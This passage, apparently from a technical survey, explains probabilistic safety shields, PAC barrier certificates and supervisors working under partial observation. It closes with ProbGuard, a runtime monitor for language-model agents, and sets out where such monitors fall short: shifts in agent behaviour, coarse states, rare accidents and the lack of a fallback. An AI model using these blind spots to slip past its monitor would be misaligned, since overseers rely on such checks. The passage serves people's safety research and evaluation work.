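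Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that engineers know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.05 and the lower bounds on the observed transitions' probabilities add up to more than 0.95, no other transition is possible, because the total would exceed 1.

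The paper calls the allowance the *violation budget*. For an action $a$ in state $x$ with allowance $q$, the two conditions of the 2025 shield remain, but the average now uses the most dangerous probabilities in the ranges:

$$q'(y) \ge \beta(y) \text{ for every } y, \qquad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x,a)} \sum_y P(y)\, q'(y) \le q,$$

where $\beta(y)$ is an upper bound on the worst-case minimal risk from $y$. For safety requirements with memory, each state also includes the mode of an automaton.

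The safety theorem requires $\beta$ at the starting state to be at most $\rho$ and the true probabilities to lie in the learned ranges. Under these conditions, every controller that complies with the shield violates the requirement with probability at most $\rho$ and can always find a valid submission. The guarantee holds during training as well as in later use.

Another theorem limits how much reward the shield can cost. Its proof follows the best safe policy for $T$ steps and then switches to one that is safe for every model in the ranges. Let $\eta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true probabilities and any in the learned ranges, and let $\kappa$ be the margin by which that safer policy stays below the threshold. Leaving out smaller error terms, the possible loss, as a share of the full range of rewards, is

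$$\gamma^T + \frac{T\eta}{\kappa + T\eta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The product $T\eta$ is the simple bound $He$ again. With $T = 40$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the fraction is 0.8, so the theorem promises little. With $\eta = 0.00001$ it falls to about 0.04. A strict threshold makes $\kappa$ small, so it takes more data to guarantee a good reward.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shield with one that had the exact model and one that treated the observed frequencies as exact. They used two versions each of the media-streaming, colour-bomb and Pac-Man tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shield met the required probability of safety in all tasks where they could build it, and its reward approached that of the shield with the exact model as the number of samples grew. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes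 too wide for any shield to meet the threshold, as in a slippery version of Pac-Man. The shield based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety target at small and moderate sample sizes.

Each safety evaluation had only 15 episodes, and even if all 15 were safe, the result would be compatible with a failure probability of 18 percent. Averaging over training and three random seeds narrows this uncertainty, but the theorem is the main reason to believe the robust shield is safe.

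### Learning the model while running

Robust shielding needs its samples before the shield can operate, and collecting them without a simulator may be dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore combines data collection, training and shielding. Engineers must know which transitions are possible, but the shield learns their probabilities from the controller's runs. By default, it recalculates the probability ranges and the permitted actions every 1,000 episodes.

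This creates a conflict between safety and learning. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 percent, and the limit is 20 percent. A shield that uses the worst-case estimate blocks the action, so the controller never gathers the data that might show it to be safe. A shield that uses the best-case estimate permits the action, but the true risk may exceed the limit. The paper uses the worst case by default, but during training the learner ignores the shield in 5 percent of steps on average and picks any available action at random. In tests that limited exploration to permitted actions, the learner missed better routes in two of the five environments.

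The shield checks only the risk over the next $h$ steps from the current state. It permits an action if the worst-case risk, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, is at most 5 percent. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. Because it ignores past risk, a shield of this kind with a limit of 0.2 would permit both risky actions in the three-state example, and the system would fail with probability 0.271 even if the shield had the exact model.

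The choice of $h$ had a large effect in two of the environments. In "crossroads", the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it might slip. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later ones are riskier. The table gives the average share of unsafe episodes for the final policies over 100 repetitions.

| Steps checked ahead | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward |
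|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

Without a shield, 99.2 percent of the gravity episodes were unsafe, so even the shortest lookahead helped.

In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, above the 5 percent limit. The lookahead was long enough, since episodes last only 20 steps. But the other aircraft moves at random, which makes its behaviour slow to learn, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the actions closest to the safest. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised the unsafe share to 12.9 percent. According to the paper, early data can make a mediocre but familiar route look safer than a better one that the learner has hardly tried, and the shield then keeps the learner on the familiar route.

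The default method for estimating probability ranges has no guarantee for finite data. The tests also included ranges that contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence, but these needed more data and sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. Even correct ranges would not limit the risk of a whole run, because the shield does not track past risk and the learner sometimes bypasses the shield in training.

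### Certificates from samples of the disturbance

Engineers often know a system's equations but not the distribution of its disturbances, such as gusts of wind. They can insert a sampled gust into the equations at any speed or position, so they can use each sample to learn about every state. They therefore need much less data than if they sampled every state and action separately.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, use this to derive guarantees that are *probably approximately correct* (PAC). Such a guarantee contains two probabilities:

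- ε limits the chance that a new disturbance breaks the safety condition, and so describes the system's future behaviour.
- δ limits the chance that the samples were so unrepresentative that the guarantee is false.

A bad set of samples affects every later run that relies on the guarantee, so repeating the runs does not average the error out. With δ = 0.001, at most one such guarantee in 1,000 is false on average, but when one is false, failures may be far more frequent than stated.

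The method searches for a *barrier function* $h$, which is positive in the region to be certified and at most zero outside the safe set. For every sampled disturbance $d$ and every safe state $x$, the next state $f(x,d)$ must satisfy

$$h(f(x,d)) \ge \gamma\, h(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

A disturbance that meets this condition cannot take the system out of the certified region, because a positive value stays positive. If $h$ has $m$ adjustable coefficients that enter linearly, the number of samples $M$ has to be at least

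$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\Big).$$

With confidence at least $1-\delta$, a run from anywhere in the certified region then stays there for $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$.

In one example with two quantities and 15 coefficients, ε was 0.01 and δ was 0.001, so the formula gives 4,382 samples. The guaranteed probability of five safe steps was 0.9509, with 99.9 percent confidence, and the certified region covered 65 percent of the safe set. A method that required safety under every possible disturbance covered 45 percent, although it used a more flexible function. Guaranteeing 99 percent safety over 40 steps with the same 15 coefficients would take about 174,000 samples. Each sample adds a constraint to the calculation, which took almost eight minutes in this example.

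The guaranteed probability of staying safe falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) avoids this by first finding a region that the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance. This requires knowing the bounded set of possible disturbances, but not their probabilities. The method then uses samples to certify that the system reaches this region within $K$ steps without leaving the safe set. Since the system stays safe from then on, the bound $(1-\varepsilon)^K$ holds forever.

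In one example, the permanently safe region covered only 10 percent of the safe set. With 1,528 samples, ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, the certified region grew to 87 percent. The guaranteed probability is lower for states that may need more steps to reach the permanently safe region, falling from 0.97 for one step to 0.86 for five and 0.63 for fifteen.

If the equations are also unknown, much less can be guaranteed. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) certify only the next step, and only for most states. They show, with a stated confidence, that from, say, 95 percent of the safe set by volume, the system stays safe for one more step with at least a chosen probability. They propose repeating this assessment at every step. But a controller could keep the system in the other 5 percent most of the time, so the result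 does not limit the risk over a whole run under an arbitrary controller.

The methods in these three papers certify a system with fixed behaviour and do not supervise a controller. Engineers could use them to certify the fallback, whose behaviour they know, but a rule for accepting the unverified controller's actions would still have to account for the risk those actions add.

### When the supervisor sees only part of the state

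Even with an exact model, the supervisor can be uncertain about the current state, for instance because no sensor detects ice. It could compute the probability of each state from its measurements so far and use those probabilities to average an action's risk over the states. This may be unsafe if the unverified controller observes more than the supervisor.

Suppose a road is icy or dry with equal probability, and only the controller can tell which. Action A crashes the car with probability 0.30 on ice and never on a dry road. Action B crashes it with probability 0.30 on a dry road and never on ice. Each has an average risk of 0.15, so a supervisor with a threshold of 0.20 accepts both. But a controller that picks A on ice and B on a dry road crashes with probability 0.30.

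To guard against such a controller, the supervisor can assume the most dangerous state that fits its measurements. It then assigns both actions a risk of 0.30 and vetoes them, even if the controller can't detect ice either and is not adversarial.

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has a guarantee of this kind. The shield may observe only which of a finite number of groups the state belongs to, while the controller observes the state itself. The safety theorem still holds, with the worst case taken over the states in a group. The reward theorem also requires that the sequence of groups and actions reveal the exact sequence of states. Otherwise the same sequence might be safe in one underlying state and dangerous in another, and the shield might have to block a safe policy.

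The grouping has no drawback when the hidden details are irrelevant to safety, like the coins in Pac-Man, but it can make the shield very restrictive when a group contains both safe and dangerous states.

### Language-model agents and models learned from their traces

Language-model agents carry out tasks by choosing actions step by step, such as calling a program or moving a household robot. There are no equations for their behaviour, but developers can record their runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a model from these recorded runs and uses it to intervene before an agent reaches an unsafe state.

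Experts choose a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The answers form a simplified state. ProbGuard then counts how often one state follows another in the traces. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability is 16.85 percent. ProbGuard adds a small constant to each count so that possible transitions that never occurred do not get a probability of zero. Experts also rule out impossible transitions.

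The result is a *Markov chain*, which gives the probability of each next state without reference to an action. At runtime, ProbGuard looks up the current state and calculates the probability that the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a set limit, ProbGuard raises an alert, prompts the agent again or halts the agent.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household agents and self-driving cars. In the household tests, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent and kept 80.4 percent of the completed tasks. The strictest halting setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 percent but completed fewer tasks. In driving, ProbGuard gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning of collisions and traffic violations at a setting with no false alarms. Stricter settings extended this to 38.66 seconds. A check took less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about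 100 milliseconds for driving.

These are useful reductions, but the guarantees for supervisors of unverified controllers do not apply to ProbGuard. Its chain describes the agent and its surroundings together, unlike an MDP, which describes how the system responds to any action. The learned probabilities depend on the agent that produced the traces, even though Wang and colleagues call the framework "policy-agnostic" because it makes no assumption about how the agent selects actions. A new language model, a different prompt or ProbGuard's own interventions can change these probabilities. If they shift by 1 percentage point per step, the risk of a 20-step task can shift by up to 18 points.

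The Markov assumption is also less plausible for an agent than for a heater. A language model's next action can depend on its whole conversation, while the chain's state records only whether a few yes-or-no conditions hold. ProbGuard assigns the same state to two runs with the stove on, even if one agent is about to turn it off and the other will leave it on. Experts can add conditions, such as whether the stove has been unattended for more than a set time, but each one can double the number of states, leaving fewer observations per state.

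The probability of a rare accident is also hard to estimate. If none of 184 visits to a state led directly to an accident, the true probability could still be as high as about 1.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. Wang and colleagues give a PAC-style analysis of how many traces the model needs, but it applies to future runs only if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the traces.

The limit also applies only to the current state, so it does not restrict the total risk of a run. Many agents have no trusted fallback with a known risk. Prompting the agent again leaves the decision with the same agent, and halting is safe only if nothing dangerous, such as a pot boiling on the stove, is already under way.
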